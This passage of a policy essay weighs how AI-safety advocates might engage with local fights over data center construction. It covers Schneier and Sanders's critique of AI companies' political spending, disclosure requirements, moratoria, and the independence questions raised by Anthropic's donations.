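The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders support the local campaigns but think AI companies may welcome an argument over construction. They write on Schneier on Security that the companies can tolerate losing many proposals and would rather have this argument than one about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. They see a greater danger in a few companies capturing the value of entire industries and using the money to control politics. They also suspect that demand for giant data centers may fade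 as smaller models improve and more AI runs on people's own devices.

They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax the computing it uses, and the public to have AI systems of its own. A computing tax might interest safety advocates for a different reason, since cheaper computing can make disaster more likely in Jensen and colleagues' race model.

Schneier and Sanders dismiss AI safety as a campaign issue. They consider Anthropic's and OpenAI's political spending "more marketing than principled concern", because both companies profit from the belief that their products are immensely powerful. That criticism depends heavily on what Anthropic does, and the company's $20 million donation gives people a reason to believe it. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and advocates who have no AI products to sell give the same warning. A law requiring independent tests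 would also bind Anthropic whatever its motives. Schneier and Sanders's argument about concentrated power would hold even if every AI company were sincere.

### What advocates can do

The easiest way to show independence is to publicly disagree with Anthropic about electricity. A group could support the RAISE Act while opposing proposals to let developers bypass county zoning. It might lose some goodwill at a company whose models it wants to study, or annoy a donor who owns shares in that company. Safety researchers such as Lifland have already criticized Anthropic's plans for pacing AI, apparently without fearing such consequences, but the prominent critics on electricity have been climate campaigners. Still, disagreeing only for appearances would be a mistake, and an advocate who thinks the country needs more power plants should say so.

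Advocates could instead support construction in return for safety requirements, as the Institute for Progress did when it proposed security standards for developers that get federal help. Bores tried a similar bargain over clean power and grid payments, but kept his proposal for testing models separate. The bargain gives companies something they want, so it may be easier to pass than a safety law alone. But advocates would lose the trust of many data center opponents. They also risk helping to expand computing capacity in return for weak requirements, or for requirements that a later president cancels, as Trump did with Biden's order.

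A narrower approach is to join data center opponents on demands that serve both groups, such as disclosure. For example, a state could require every large data center to report its main tenant, its maximum power draw and whether anyone would train frontier models there. Neighbors would learn which company's promises apply to them, and officials would learn where to look for the most dangerous work. Advocates could support the rule without repeating bad statistics about water use or taking sides among Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's companies, since it would apply to all of them.

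But such demands are rarely made on their own. New York's bill includes transparency standards and protection for ratepayers, but also a one-year halt on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026). An advocate who wanted only the transparency standards would have to support the halt as well or ask for a separate bill. Companies would probably also object that naming tenants reveals their plans to competitors and makes the sites easier to attack.

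Supporting a full moratorium, as Sanders and Lasher do, gives advocates the most influence if it is national and tied to a strong safety law, and much less if it is state or local. Advocates would also share responsibility for effects such as lost construction jobs and slower access to useful AI, and some would be supporting a measure they don't think works.

Advocates can also stay out of data center disputes, as Public First Action appears to have done. This saves money for work on AI safety laws and avoids arguments about noise and groundwater, where they have no special expertise. Staying out is harder for a group that takes Anthropic's money, because opponents may read its silence as loyalty to a donor. An independent group runs less of this risk, but its silence still lets others decide what being tough on AI means.
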